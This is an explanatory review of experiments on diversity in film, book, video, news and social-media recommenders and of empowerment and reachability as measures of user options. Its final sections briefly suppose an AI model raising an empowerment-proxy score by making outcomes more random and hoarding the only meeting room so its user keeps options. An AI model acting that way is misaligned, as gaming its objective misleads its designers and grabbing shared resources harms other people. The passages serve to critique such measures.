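*Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) describes a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. The researchers first interviewed 17 active users. Twelve of the 16 who answered had felt "pigeonholed", meaning the site kept recommending the same sort of film. But of the ten who said how they felt about this, six were neutral and thought that narrow or broad recommendations could each be useful, depending on the situation.

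The researchers sorted every film into one of 24 clusters, using the tags that users attach to films. They built two additions to the homepage. The first was a row of broad recommendations that led to a page of 24 films, one from each cluster, chosen from those that best matched the person. The second had the same row plus a slider with five levels. The lowest level drew on five similar clusters, and each higher level added about five more.

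For six weeks in late 2022, 1,859 active users saw the row, the row with the slider, or an unchanged homepage. All three groups got a notice about a change, so the notice alone could not explain a difference between them. Sun and colleagues analysed people with narrower and broader viewing histories separately, and followed both for three months after removing the row and slider.

| | Unchanged | Broad row | Row and slider |
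|---|---|---|---|
| **Users with narrower histories** | | | |
| Logins per month, during the test | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Logins per month, afterwards | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Film pages opened per session, afterwards | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| **Users with broader histories** | | | |
| Films rated, during the test | 9.2 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Films saved to watch later per session, during the test | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
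| Films saved to watch later per session, afterwards | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

People with narrower histories logged in more often both during the test and after the additions were removed, which makes this the most convincing result in the experiment. People with broader histories saved fewer films to watch later, although one might expect them to enjoy the wider choice most. This drop appeared during the test for users with the slider, and was clearest afterwards for users with only the row. One user complained that the site predicted ratings below 3 for many of the broad recommendations and said, "I'd rather skip those."

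The additions brought people back to the site, which would probably count as a success on a commercial platform that measured logins, though someone who opens MovieLens to find a film for the weekend might not agree. Sun and colleagues also found no significant effect on the variety of films people rated.

These results should be read with caution because the researchers made dozens of comparisons, and a few would look significant by chance. The division into narrower and broader users also seems unstable. Among people whose homepage was unchanged, those with narrower histories rated a slightly more varied set of films during the test than those with broader histories.

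### When readers want something different

A field experiment on a Chinese e-book platform adjusted recommendations to what each person had been reading that week, whereas the MovieLens researchers had divided people by their long-term habits. Shi, Liu and colleagues had found that a typical reader stuck to one genre in a week but moved between genres over several months (online appendix to *Ephemeral State-dependent Recommendation for Digital Content*). They called a one-genre week "fixation" and a week with several genres "foraging".

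The experiment divided about 108,000 readers among six recommendation rules. The comparison group was recommended books from genres they had read in the past three months. The table shows how many percentage points each of the other five rules added to or took from the rate at which people read the recommended books, relative to that group.

| Rule for choosing the recommended genre | Difference |
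|---|---|
| Always outside the genres of the past three months | −1.8 |
| Always outside the genres of the past week | −0.5 |
| Always within the genres of the past week | +0.5 |
| Different after a one-genre week, similar after a mixed week | +1.4 |
| Similar after a one-genre week, different after a mixed week | +2.8 |

Constant diversification did worst. The best rule offered more of the same to people absorbed in one genre and something different to people who were already exploring. Payments were also highest under the best rule and lowest under constant diversification. This fits the Spotify records, where exploration came in bursts, and suggests that a platform can lose much of the benefit of breadth by offering it at the wrong time.

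However, the match between book and reader does not seem to explain these figures by itself. Let a and b be the contributions of one-genre readers given similar and different books, respectively, and let c and d be the same for readers with a mixed week. The two fixed rules, which always follow the past week, give a + c and b + d. The two switching rules give b + c and a + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the totals would be equal if only the match mattered, but the fixed rules total about 0 points and the switching rules about 4.2.

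Something other than the match must have helped. Part of the switching rules' advantage may have come simply from not doing the same thing every day. Under these rules, a reader whose habits shifted from day to day would have seen a mixture of similar and different books, while a fixed rule never varied. The best rule still clearly beat its exact opposite, so timing probably matters too.

### How a feed changes after a push

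Because of the feedback loop, a brief push towards unfamiliar material could keep affecting the feed after the push ends. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied an accidental example on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform tried to get people to sleep more with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time for bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform added a bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until the user had received one of them.

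The campaign ran for about a week. In a sample of 200,000 people, 18 per cent of the treated group and 2 per cent of the comparison group got a reminder. The treated group used the app 15 per cent *more* at night during the campaign, and about 2 per cent more overall. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

Their feeds had changed as well. The table shows how much the share of recommendations from selected categories differed from the comparison group's.

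| | Campaign week | Next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Current affairs and news | −1.8% | −1.3% |
| Books | −2.4% | −2.4% |

These are relative changes. Games, for example, rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 per cent of recommendations. The categories that gained most tended to be those the platform already recommended to celebrity fans. Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content, that their response to the reminders revealed this, and that the algorithm updated its estimate of their tastes.

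Luo and colleagues observed the change in recommendations and inferred the update from it. The platform also uses the time of day to rank videos, so if treated users stayed up later, they could have received more games and less news simply because games suit late-night viewing better. Luo and colleagues expected celebrity recommendations to change most among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates point that way, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

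The effect is also surprisingly large. The results imply that night-time use nearly doubled that week among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, after a single video of under 30 seconds. Other researchers should try to replicate this result before platforms rely on it.

The campaign was not a breadth objective, and Luo and colleagues did not measure whether feeds became more varied overall. Books and news declined, so the campaign did not widen the feed in every direction. Still, as in the listening studies, anyone who tests breadth this way has to distinguish a lasting change in users' tastes from the recommender's adaptation. Unlike the campaign's effects, those in Spotify's podcast experiment shrank quickly, although conditions there changed after the test.

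### Breadth that users set themselves

A platform can let users choose how much breadth they want instead of guessing. A slider is an obvious way to do this, but people may not use it. MovieLens users who had one adjusted it less than once on average, and their survey answers suggest they were slightly more satisfied with the row of broad recommendations without a slider.

Typing a request may be easier. During 2026, several large platforms introduced controls that let people describe or edit what they want to see:

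- Social Media Today reports that Instagram extended its "Your Algorithm" topic list, which it first tested on short videos in October 2025, to the Explore page and then to the main feed.
- YouTube introduced a custom homepage feed that viewers build with a written prompt. By May 2026 it was available in English to signed-in viewers in the United States, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *"Your Custom Feed" feature on YouTube* (2026).
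- In October 2026, Facebook began letting people add topics and explain in their own words what they want more or less of. A language model interprets the request, and the feed can change within the same session.

None of these controls is itself a breadth objective, because a person can use them to ask for pottery, jazz and local history, or for nothing but football. Instagram fills in the topic list from people's past activity in the app, so someone who only edits that list starts from her existing habits. To go further, she has to think of a topic that isn't listed, and the feed gives her little help with interests she doesn't know exist.

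Facebook also treats a user's typed request as only one input to its recommendations. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), it combines the text with everything it already infers from likes, comments and viewing. Kumari (2026) points out in *Tired of AI slop?* that the ranking systems still determine what appears. In its announcement, Meta promises more relevant recommendations but gives no test results.

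Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what happens when a person's request to a recommender conflicts with what they do next. He imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The friend's results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. If the reader asks it to stop and then opens one related article, a system that treats the request as just another signal may start showing them again.

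The conflict is sharper when people ask for a broader feed. Suppose, with invented weights, that a request for more science counts for 10 points and each football video someone watches counts for 1. After 11 football videos, football is ahead again. People ask for a broader feed because their habits are narrow, so those habits will keep counting against the request.

Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the person changes it, while softer requests such as "show less" can adapt. He also wants tests of whether an excluded topic comes back early. Outsiders can run some of these tests with automated accounts, as *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) did for YouTube's "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons. Automated accounts can show what a button does to a feed, but not whether a person who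 asked for more variety was glad to get it.

### Successful launches and missing failures

Platforms have more reason to publish tests of breadth objectives that succeeded than tests that failed. A success makes a good conference paper and helps to recruit engineers, while publishing a failure reveals the company's plans and weaknesses for little return. If 40 teams tested changes that had no effect, about one would find a statistically significant improvement by chance at the usual threshold. If only that team published, readers would see one success and none of the failures. The YouTube and Taobao tests had far more users than any academic experiment, so large effects in them are less likely to be due to chance, but readers still don't know how many other attempts the companies abandoned.

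The choice of measure is a more serious problem than chance. A good list might help a viewer find a film in two minutes instead of twenty, and a pottery video might lead someone to join a studio and spend her evenings there. Both people would be better off but would use the platform less. A company that judges breadth by watch time would count both as failures and probably drop the change, and nobody outside would hear of it. Published tests can therefore show that some kinds of breadth also raise engagement, but not how often breadth helps people without raising engagement.

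The opposite error is also possible. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a campaign to reduce night-time use increased it, which the platform's usual measures would have counted as an improvement. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use similar campaigns to find out what people want, but acknowledge that this is in tension with the aim of helping people sleep. They had no data on how users felt.

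YouTube says views immediately fell by 20 per cent when it began to take watch time into account. It kept the change because it believed viewers were getting more value. A platform can therefore accept a large drop in a measure it cares about, though YouTube gave up views for watch time, which is another kind of engagement. It later added surveys because people sometimes regret what they have spent time watching. Surveys of that kind could in principle justify a breadth objective that reduces use.

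YouTube is monitoring its custom feed's effect on "views, watch time, and revenue", according to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*. Even the work on exploration at Google defends a temporary drop in engagement on the grounds that later gains should make up for it. The MovieLens and e-book experiments are useful partly because they reported what went wrong, including fewer saved films and less reading under constant diversification. But the e-book experiment still used reading and payments to evaluate its rules, so it doesn't show whether readers who tried an unfamiliar genre and gave up were glad they had tried it.

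## News experiments: diversity as a civic goal

Music services and bookshops broaden their recommendations because customers may enjoy the result or come back more often. The usual argument for broader news recommendations is that democracy needs citizens who know about important events and have heard views other than their own, even if they would rather read something else. Clicks and satisfaction surveys can't show whether a broader feed achieves this. Designers also have to decide what kind of diversity democracy needs, and theorists of democracy disagree about that.

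### Metrics from theories of democracy

Besides the liberal and critical theories, Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider two others. Participatory theory expects citizens to play an active part in their community, so a recommender should tell everyone about the same main issues, in language each reader can follow. Deliberative theory expects citizens to weigh opposing arguments, so a recommender should offer calm articles from several sides. Five measures turn the four theories into numbers:

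- Calibration compares the topics and writing style of a feed with what the reader has chosen before.
- Fragmentation is high when different readers see different news stories. Two articles about the same event count as one story, and stories near the top of the feed count more.
- Activation compares how emotional the recommended articles are with how emotional the available articles are.
- Representation compares the share of each opinion in the feed with a target share.
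- Alternative voices compares how often the recommendations mention people from minority groups and from the majority, allowing for how often each group appears in the available articles.

| Theory | Match with reader's topics | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | High | High | – | – | – |
| Participatory | Low | Low | Medium | As in society | Medium |
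| Deliberative | – | Low | Low | Equal | – |
| Critical | – | – | High | Inverse | High |

Suppose a newspaper has published many articles about a proposed wind farm, and 80 per cent of the opinions in them favour it. A participatory feed should match this 80/20 split, a deliberative feed should give each side half, and a critical feed should reverse the split. The representation score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hasan and Bunescu also used to measure surprise:

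score = Σ target share × ln(target share ÷ share in the feed)

The sum runs over the opinions, and a score of 0 means a perfect match. A feed split evenly between the two sides scores 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.19 against the participatory target.

| Feed (for/against) | Participatory target | Deliberative target | Critical target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
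| 50/50 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 20/80 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0 |

The first feed is perfect under participatory theory and the worst of the three under critical theory.

Individual and aggregate diversity can conflict in news too. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) describes earlier work in which all readers received the same varied selection of articles. A deliberative designer would welcome the low fragmentation, while a liberal designer would object that a football fan and an amateur economist got the same feed.

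The measures are crude, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge. Activation relies on software that scores how positive or negative the wording is, and assumes that strong wording moves readers to act. Alternative voices counts every mention of a person from a minority, so an article attacking refugees could improve the score. The participatory target also reproduces any bias in the newspaper's coverage. If 80 per cent of the opinions it publishes favour the wind farm because its journalists do, a feed that matches that share doesn't represent the public.

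### What people see and what they read

All five measures describe exposure. A diverse feed serves democracy only if people also read what it offers and the reading changes what they know or think.

People may read a narrower range of news than an app recommends to them. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed 17,512 clicks in a mobile news app from January to June 2026 and found that they were concentrated in fewer news categories than the app's recommendations. The difference remained for the 251 users with the fullest records after Park allowed for people clicking on far fewer articles than the app recommends.

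About 11 per cent of the articles people clicked on appeared in their recommendations for that day, compared with the 9 per cent that Park's chance baseline predicted. People reached many articles by other routes, such as headline modules, category tabs and search, so even a large change to this app's recommendations would directly affect only part of what people read. The logs don't show which recommendations people looked at, or whether they finished the articles they opened.

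### Following the other side on Twitter

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Americans to see opposing views. In October 2017, they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. Each day the account retweeted 24 messages from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the other side politically. Participants agreed to follow it without knowing what it would post.

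About 65 per cent of the Democrats and 57 per cent of the Republicans accepted, so exposure rose for most people in each group. The researchers paid participants to take weekly quizzes that checked whether they had read the tweets. Few people followed the tweets closely throughout, and only 53 of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group answered every question correctly.

Participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements before and after the experiment. On a seven-point scale, Republicans in the treatment group became 0.12 points more conservative than those in the comparison group. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which was not statistically significant. The Republican result is a backfire effect, in which exposure to opposing views strengthens a person's existing views.

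Bail and colleagues estimated a much larger effect, 0.60 points, for Republicans who answered all the quiz questions, and reported that the effect grew with compliance. This pattern isn't separate evidence that reading more tweets made people more conservative. Estimates of this kind roughly divide the average effect on everyone in the treatment group by the share who complied, so a stricter definition of compliance lowers the share and raises the estimate. For Republicans who simply followed the account, the division gives 0.12 ÷ 0.57 = 0.21, close to the reported 0.19.

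The experiment also can't show that opposing arguments caused the change, because the tweets added politics to people's feeds and came from prominent figures, who tend to be more partisan than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues suggest that hostility to elites may have made the backfire worse.

### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that took the opposite approach with 23,377 consenting Facebook users during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a treated user's political leaning. Meta employees worked on the study, but the company had no right to block publication.

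Like-minded sources provided 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the comparison group. Posts from the other side increased modestly, and posts from sources with no clear leaning increased more. Treated users engaged less with like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer of them, but they were more likely to engage with each one they saw, so engagement fell by less than exposure.

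Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including belief in false claims, ideological extremity and affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one). The results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, but not smaller ones.

The intervention also changed people's political reading less than it may seem. For the median American user, political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of the feed, and 55 per cent of those came from like-minded sources. In a feed of 1,000 posts with these shares, about 38 would be political posts from like-minded sources, and cutting those by a third would remove about 13.

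### Adding news to people's feeds

A platform can also nudge people towards news outside their usual sources. In a field experiment published in 2021, Levy asked social media users to subscribe to news organisations with opposing political leanings. This reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

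Stray and colleagues tested a version that required no action from the user. Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election and compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. One of them, Add News, inserted articles from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, matched to each participant's interests. These articles could make up to 15 per cent of the feed.

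| Outcome of Add News | Effect |
|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.044 standard deviations |
| Reported experience of the platforms | −0.068 standard deviations |
| Knowledge of recent news | No significant effect |

The effect on polarisation is very small. If people's scores follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. It is also uncertain, because the study tested many outcomes and only two of the five rankings significantly reduced polarisation. Another ranking, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value, but its effect on polarisation was not statistically significant.

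The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale across all five rankings. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. They could still use ordinary feeds on their phones, so changing every feed might have a larger effect. The main results include time spent on each platform but not how many of the added articles people read, so they don't show whether reading those articles changed people's attitudes.

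Six months of extra news did not make people better informed, which is odd because two weeks of it did in another experiment. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025) reported that experiment, which involved 3,395 people in France and Germany. Some followed two trusted, non-partisan news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp, and the rest followed accounts that did not cover news. The news followers learned more, judged claims more accurately and trusted the news more. They had agreed to follow the accounts, which may have made them pay more attention than people who came across extra articles in a feed.

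The choice of test may matter too. Stray and colleagues asked people to judge five headlines about top political stories of the previous few weeks, which many participants would have heard about anyway during an election campaign. The European experiment compared news with no news, so it doesn't show that more varied news has the same benefits.

### Random opinions in a simulated feed

Proma, Baten and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, tried the simplest way to broaden what people see, which is to show them opinions at random. The team, based mainly at the University of Rochester, published the study in a journal in 2026.

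In each of five rounds, 163 participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate a statement about spending money on climate change, and explained their answer. They then read three other people's answers, could change their own, and chose three people to follow in the next round. For 82 participants, the system suggested people with similar opinions and showed them the answers of everyone they followed. For the other 81, it suggested people at random, and only one of the three answers they read came from someone they had chosen.

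| | Similar opinions | Random opinions |
|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their rating | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| Average distance from people they followed | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Average distance from suggested people they didn't follow | 1.23 | 2.10 |

The distances are in points on the rating scale. Random suggestions clearly broadened exposure, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their ratings.

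The university's announcement, *Your Social Media Feed Is Built to Agree with You* (Auburn, 2026), makes the stronger claim that people who see a wider range of perspectives "become more open to differing views". Its evidence is that the random group followed people whose opinions were further from their own. But the other group had little chance to do the same, because almost everyone the system suggested to them had a similar opinion. The random group had more choice, and they tended to choose the people whose opinions were closest to theirs. Their networks became more varied because the suggestions did, which doesn't show that they had become more open.

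### Why exposure changes more than attitudes

A platform can change which articles people see, but it has less effect on what they read, and less still on their attitudes. Suppose a platform adds 20 articles with opposing views to a reader's feed each month, and she opens two and finishes one. She has also heard about the subject from friends, television and years of earlier reading. One article would have to be unusually persuasive to change her mind, and if she follows politics closely, she may already know its argument.

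Experiments that don't let people choose can therefore be misleading. Liu and colleagues point out that many persuasion studies assign people a video they can't avoid. This measures what would happen if everyone had to watch, but on most platforms the people who would find a video most challenging can skip it.

How much reading changes an attitude also depends on the kind of attitude. A convincing article about wind farms could change a reader's view of wind farms without changing how she feels about Republicans. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to the selection and ranking of posts affected what people believed. The posts were short arguments on six political and social topics, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative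 SoMe algorithms can help users*. Beliefs about particular topics may be easier to change than party loyalties, and posts probably have more influence in an experiment, where people have little other information.

Even with more than 20,000 participants, the Facebook experiment also could not have ruled out an effect as small as the 0.044 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found. The two results are therefore compatible, and both suggest that changing a feed for a few months has at most a slight effect on how people feel about the parties.

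Later experiments have not supported the fear that exposure to opposing views generally backfires. Levy's subscriptions and the Add News ranking both improved feelings towards the other party, and the Facebook experiment found no measurable change. Bail and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that two studies failed to replicate earlier findings that factual corrections made people hold false beliefs more firmly.

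But none of these experiments repeated Bail and colleagues' design. Levy measured feelings about parties, as did Stray and colleagues, while Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy. The Facebook experiment did measure ideology, but it mostly replaced like-minded posts with neutral ones. Republicans in Bail and colleagues' study also moved by only about 0.11 standard deviations on average, a shift just too small for the Facebook experiment to rule out. Backfire may still happen when partisan Twitter users see a stream of messages from the other side's politicians, but that is a poor reason to expect harm from ordinary articles by credible outlets.

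### Who decides what counts as diverse

A designer who chooses a kind of diversity also decides what is good for readers. If a deliberative feed gives opponents of the wind farm half the space, it treats a minority view as equal to the majority's, and a reader could fairly say she never asked for this. The objection is stronger when the aim is to change attitudes. Someone who believes the other party threatens democracy might not want to feel warmer towards it, or cooler towards her own. The participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment had consented to it, but a platform could introduce the same ranking without asking anyone.

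Stray and colleagues accept that such algorithms raise serious ethical and political questions. They say they want to make conflict more constructive rather than eliminate it. Many people share that goal, but it is a political one. Under critical theory, a feed should make room for anger that a calmer ranking would push down.

The usual reply is that every feed has to put something first. Park notes that ranking news involves editorial, commercial and democratic value judgements. A platform that ranks by engagement has decided that the posts most likely to get a reaction deserve the most attention, and this decision also suits its business. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets chosen by its engagement ranking, so such a platform can't simply claim to give people what they want. Engagement ranking also doesn't fully satisfy liberal theory, under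 which a recommender should still inform people about prominent issues at election time.

This reply shows that engagement ranking isn't neutral, but it doesn't justify every alternative designers might choose. An engagement ranking at least responds to what each reader does, whereas a civic ranking may deliberately override it. Newspaper editors have always made such choices, and on the German news site that Claussen and colleagues studied, even the algorithm could only pick from articles the editor had already selected. But a reader who dislikes one newspaper's judgement can buy another. She has fewer alternatives to a social network that all her friends use, so its owners need a better justification for choosing on her behalf. Vrijenhoek and colleagues want media companies to be open about how they define and measure diversity, which would at least let readers see the choice and challenge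 it.

Readers could also choose for themselves, but this may not produce the breadth that civic theories call for. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) gave some people a tool for steering their news recommendations. Across all users of the tool, the political diversity of the news they saw was not noticeably different from that of people without it.

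People may have little personal reason to choose a civic feed. If Add News reduces hostility between parties, much of the benefit goes to other people, while the user likes her own feed slightly less. An opt-in version will mostly reach people who already want varied news, but a platform that turns it on for everyone has to defend that decision to people who would have refused.

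## Rewarding human options compared with rewarding breadth

Someone who never opens the science articles in her feed gains little from seeing them, but she may still be glad she could find them if she wanted to. Breadth objectives change what a system shows people, while an assistant rewarded for widening human options is supposed to change what people can do, whether or not they do it. This difference affects how much we can learn about such assistants from the evidence on breadth objectives.

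### Measuring what a person can bring about

The usual measure of a person's options is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations.

Empowerment is the channel capacity between a person's actions and later states of the world. In information theory, the capacity of a channel such as a telephone line is the most information that it can reliably carry. Here, the person's action is the signal that goes in, and the later state is what comes out:

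empowerment = highest possible value of [H(later state) − H(later state, given the action)]

H is entropy, in bits. The first term is large when many different states could come about. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did, so subtracting it removes variety due to chance. We find the highest value by considering every way of mixing the available actions, without predicting what the person will do.

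If each action has only one possible result, the second term is 0 and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. Increasing the number of reachable states from one to eight raises empowerment from log₂ 1 = 0 to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical music player with eight buttons and eight genres.

| What the buttons do | Entropy of what plays | Entropy left, given the button | Empowerment |
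|---|---|---|---|
| All play jazz | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each plays its own genre | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Each plays a random genre | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Each plays its own genre half the time and a random one otherwise | 3 | 2.22 | 0.78 |

The third player would get the highest possible diversity score, because all eight genres come up equally often. But its empowerment is 0 because the listener has no influence over what she hears. Unreliable buttons also lower empowerment sharply (last row).

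The formula doesn't account for what the listener likes. If she enjoys only jazz and blues, the second player still scores 3 bits, while a player with one button for each of those two genres scores 1. A player with eight genres she dislikes would also score 3. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that this problem has no upper limit. An assistant that maximises empowerment can choose an interface that gives a person enormous influence over things irrelevant to any goal, and reject one that would let them achieve every goal they might have.

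### Reachability in recommender systems

The closest counterpart to empowerment in recommender research is reachability. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, count an item as reachable for a user if some allowed change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. The allowed changes might be edits to old ratings or reactions to a new batch of recommendations. From this they define two percentages:

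- A user's recourse is the share of items she hasn't seen that she could reach.
- Availability is the share of all items that at least one user could reach.

Availability is a stricter requirement than it may sound, because some items can be impossible to reach however people rate things. Many recommenders give each film a list of numbers and each viewer a matching list of weights, then predict a rating by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. In an invented example, each film has one number for action and one for romance.

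| Viewer's weights (action, romance) | Action film (5, 1) | Romance (1, 5) | Action romance (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The action romance lies exactly halfway between the other two films, so its predicted rating is always the average of theirs. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so a system that recommends only its top film will never pick this one, even for someone who would love it. A system that recommends two films would include it. Dean and colleagues prove that, in general, a system that shows one item can recommend only the items at the corners of the shape that encloses all the items.

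They then examined models trained on 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from MovieLens. A model with 16 numbers per film had only about 60 per cent availability for people who had seen fewer than 100 films. Models with 256 or 512 numbers per film had about 99 per cent, because fewer films lie between others when there are more dimensions. These figures are minimums, since the test can miss some available films. The unavailable films tended to have fewer and lower ratings. If a system never recommends them, they will also collect fewer new ratings.

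Larger models can give users less control. To be sure of reaching everything available, a person needs to be able to change about as many ratings as the model has dimensions. When Dean and colleagues simulated people who could only react to five new films, the smaller models gave them more recourse. Five random films also gave slightly more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings. This directly links breadth to options, because people who can react to a more varied set of items have more ways to steer the system. *Improving Reachability and Navigability in Recommender Systems* (2015) similarly reports that standard algorithms made it difficult for people to move around a site by following recommendations from item to item, and that simple diversification helped.

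Many recommenders choose partly at random, so *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) replaces the yes-or-no definition with a probability. An item's maximum reachability is the highest chance of recommendation a user could give it through any allowed action. Suppose a system shows its top item 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random from 100 others. If the user can move an item to the top, its maximum reachability is 0.9. Otherwise it is 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.001, whatever the user does. Randomness can therefore give an item some chance of appearing without giving the user control over it. To measure control, Curmei and colleagues divide the maximum by the item's chance of appearing if the user does nothing special.

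They also prove that making items reachable need not reduce accuracy. In the film example, a designer could add a third number to each film: 0 for the action film and the romance, and 2.83 for the action romance. Every viewer's weight for this number starts at 0, so no predicted rating changes. But the action romance no longer lies between the other two films. If a viewer's later ratings move all three of her weights to 0.5, the action romance scores 4.4 and the other two films score 3. The proof assumes that the viewer can rate enough sufficiently different films and that ratings can be as high or low as she likes, so a real five-star scale might not give her this much control.

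Reachability describes the best a user could do in theory, but few users could manage it because, as Curmei and colleagues point out, finding the right ratings to change would require full knowledge of the model. MovieLens users who had a simple slider for breadth adjusted it less than once on average, so it seems unlikely that many would edit dozens of old ratings to get one film recommended. Dean and colleagues warn that an audit may give "an appearance of fairness without substance" if it ignores how people behave.

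### What is shown, chosen, obtainable and valued

Reachability and empowerment measure what people could obtain, exposure diversity measures what a system shows them, and consumption diversity measures what they choose. None of these measures captures what people value, which researchers have to learn from ratings, surveys and interviews. These four quantities can differ widely, even for one listener. Suppose she likes jazz, blues and folk, and tries four services for a month.

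| Service | Genres shown | Genres she plays through | Genres she can get when she wants | Those she likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix of eight genres, no search | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Jazz only, no search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jazz by default, with search across eight genres | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Menu of the five genres she dislikes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The random mix would score highest on a breadth objective, whether that objective rewards exposure or consumption. The service with search would score highest on empowerment, at 3 bits, but the menu of disliked genres would come second, at 2.3 bits. The other two services both score 0.

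The second and third services would have identical usage logs, because she never used the search. She might still pay more for the third to have the option of searching. Spotify can use its logs to measure how varied people's listening is, but not how much people value being able to play something else.

Search also adds options without adding to the page. A search box takes up the same space whether it covers eight genres or eight hundred, whereas a longer menu gives people more to read and compare. Studies of choice overload therefore apply best to assistants that present lists of options, and probably apply less to assistants that keep options available without listing them.

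### Where the comparison with recommenders holds

Substitutes for empowerment can fail in the same ways as measures of breadth. The Diversity Bonus that Du and colleagues used is the variance of simulated end states, which depends on how far apart the states are as well as how many there are. If a person can end up at position 0 or position 10, the variance is 25 and her empowerment is 1 bit. If she can end up at any of the eight positions from 1 to 8, her empowerment rises to 3 bits, but the variance falls to 5.25. Average distance between films has the same weakness, since two very different films can score higher than a large and useful selection of similar ones.

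The bonus also assumes that chance affects all states equally and much less than the person's actions do. If some situations are much more unpredictable than others, the bonus could reward the unpredictable ones. Some measures of unexpectedness have the same flaw, as Vente and colleagues found with their random algorithm. This suggests that a designer who uses a substitute for empowerment should check whether an assistant could raise its score by making outcomes more random.

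Measures of options also depend on how the designer divides up the world, as entropy depends on genre labels. Suppose a kitchen assistant can unlock a second cupboard, so that a person can put each of three mugs in either one. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements, or 3 bits, the same as a choice between eight cities to live in. The designer could leave the mugs out of the description of the world, but would have to do this for every distinction that doesn't matter to the person. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a standard way to do this, in which a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that count. Choosing the sensor takes much the same judgement as choosing genres for a diversity score.

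Effects on individuals and groups can conflict in both cases, but for different reasons. In the diversity paradox, they conflict because many people follow the same suggestions. With assistants, they may conflict because options are scarce. For example, an assistant could book the only meeting room every afternoon in case its user wants it, which would give her more options and her colleagues fewer. The recommender evidence is a good reason to measure effects on individuals and groups separately, but it doesn't show how often assistants would cause this kind of conflict.

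### Where it breaks down

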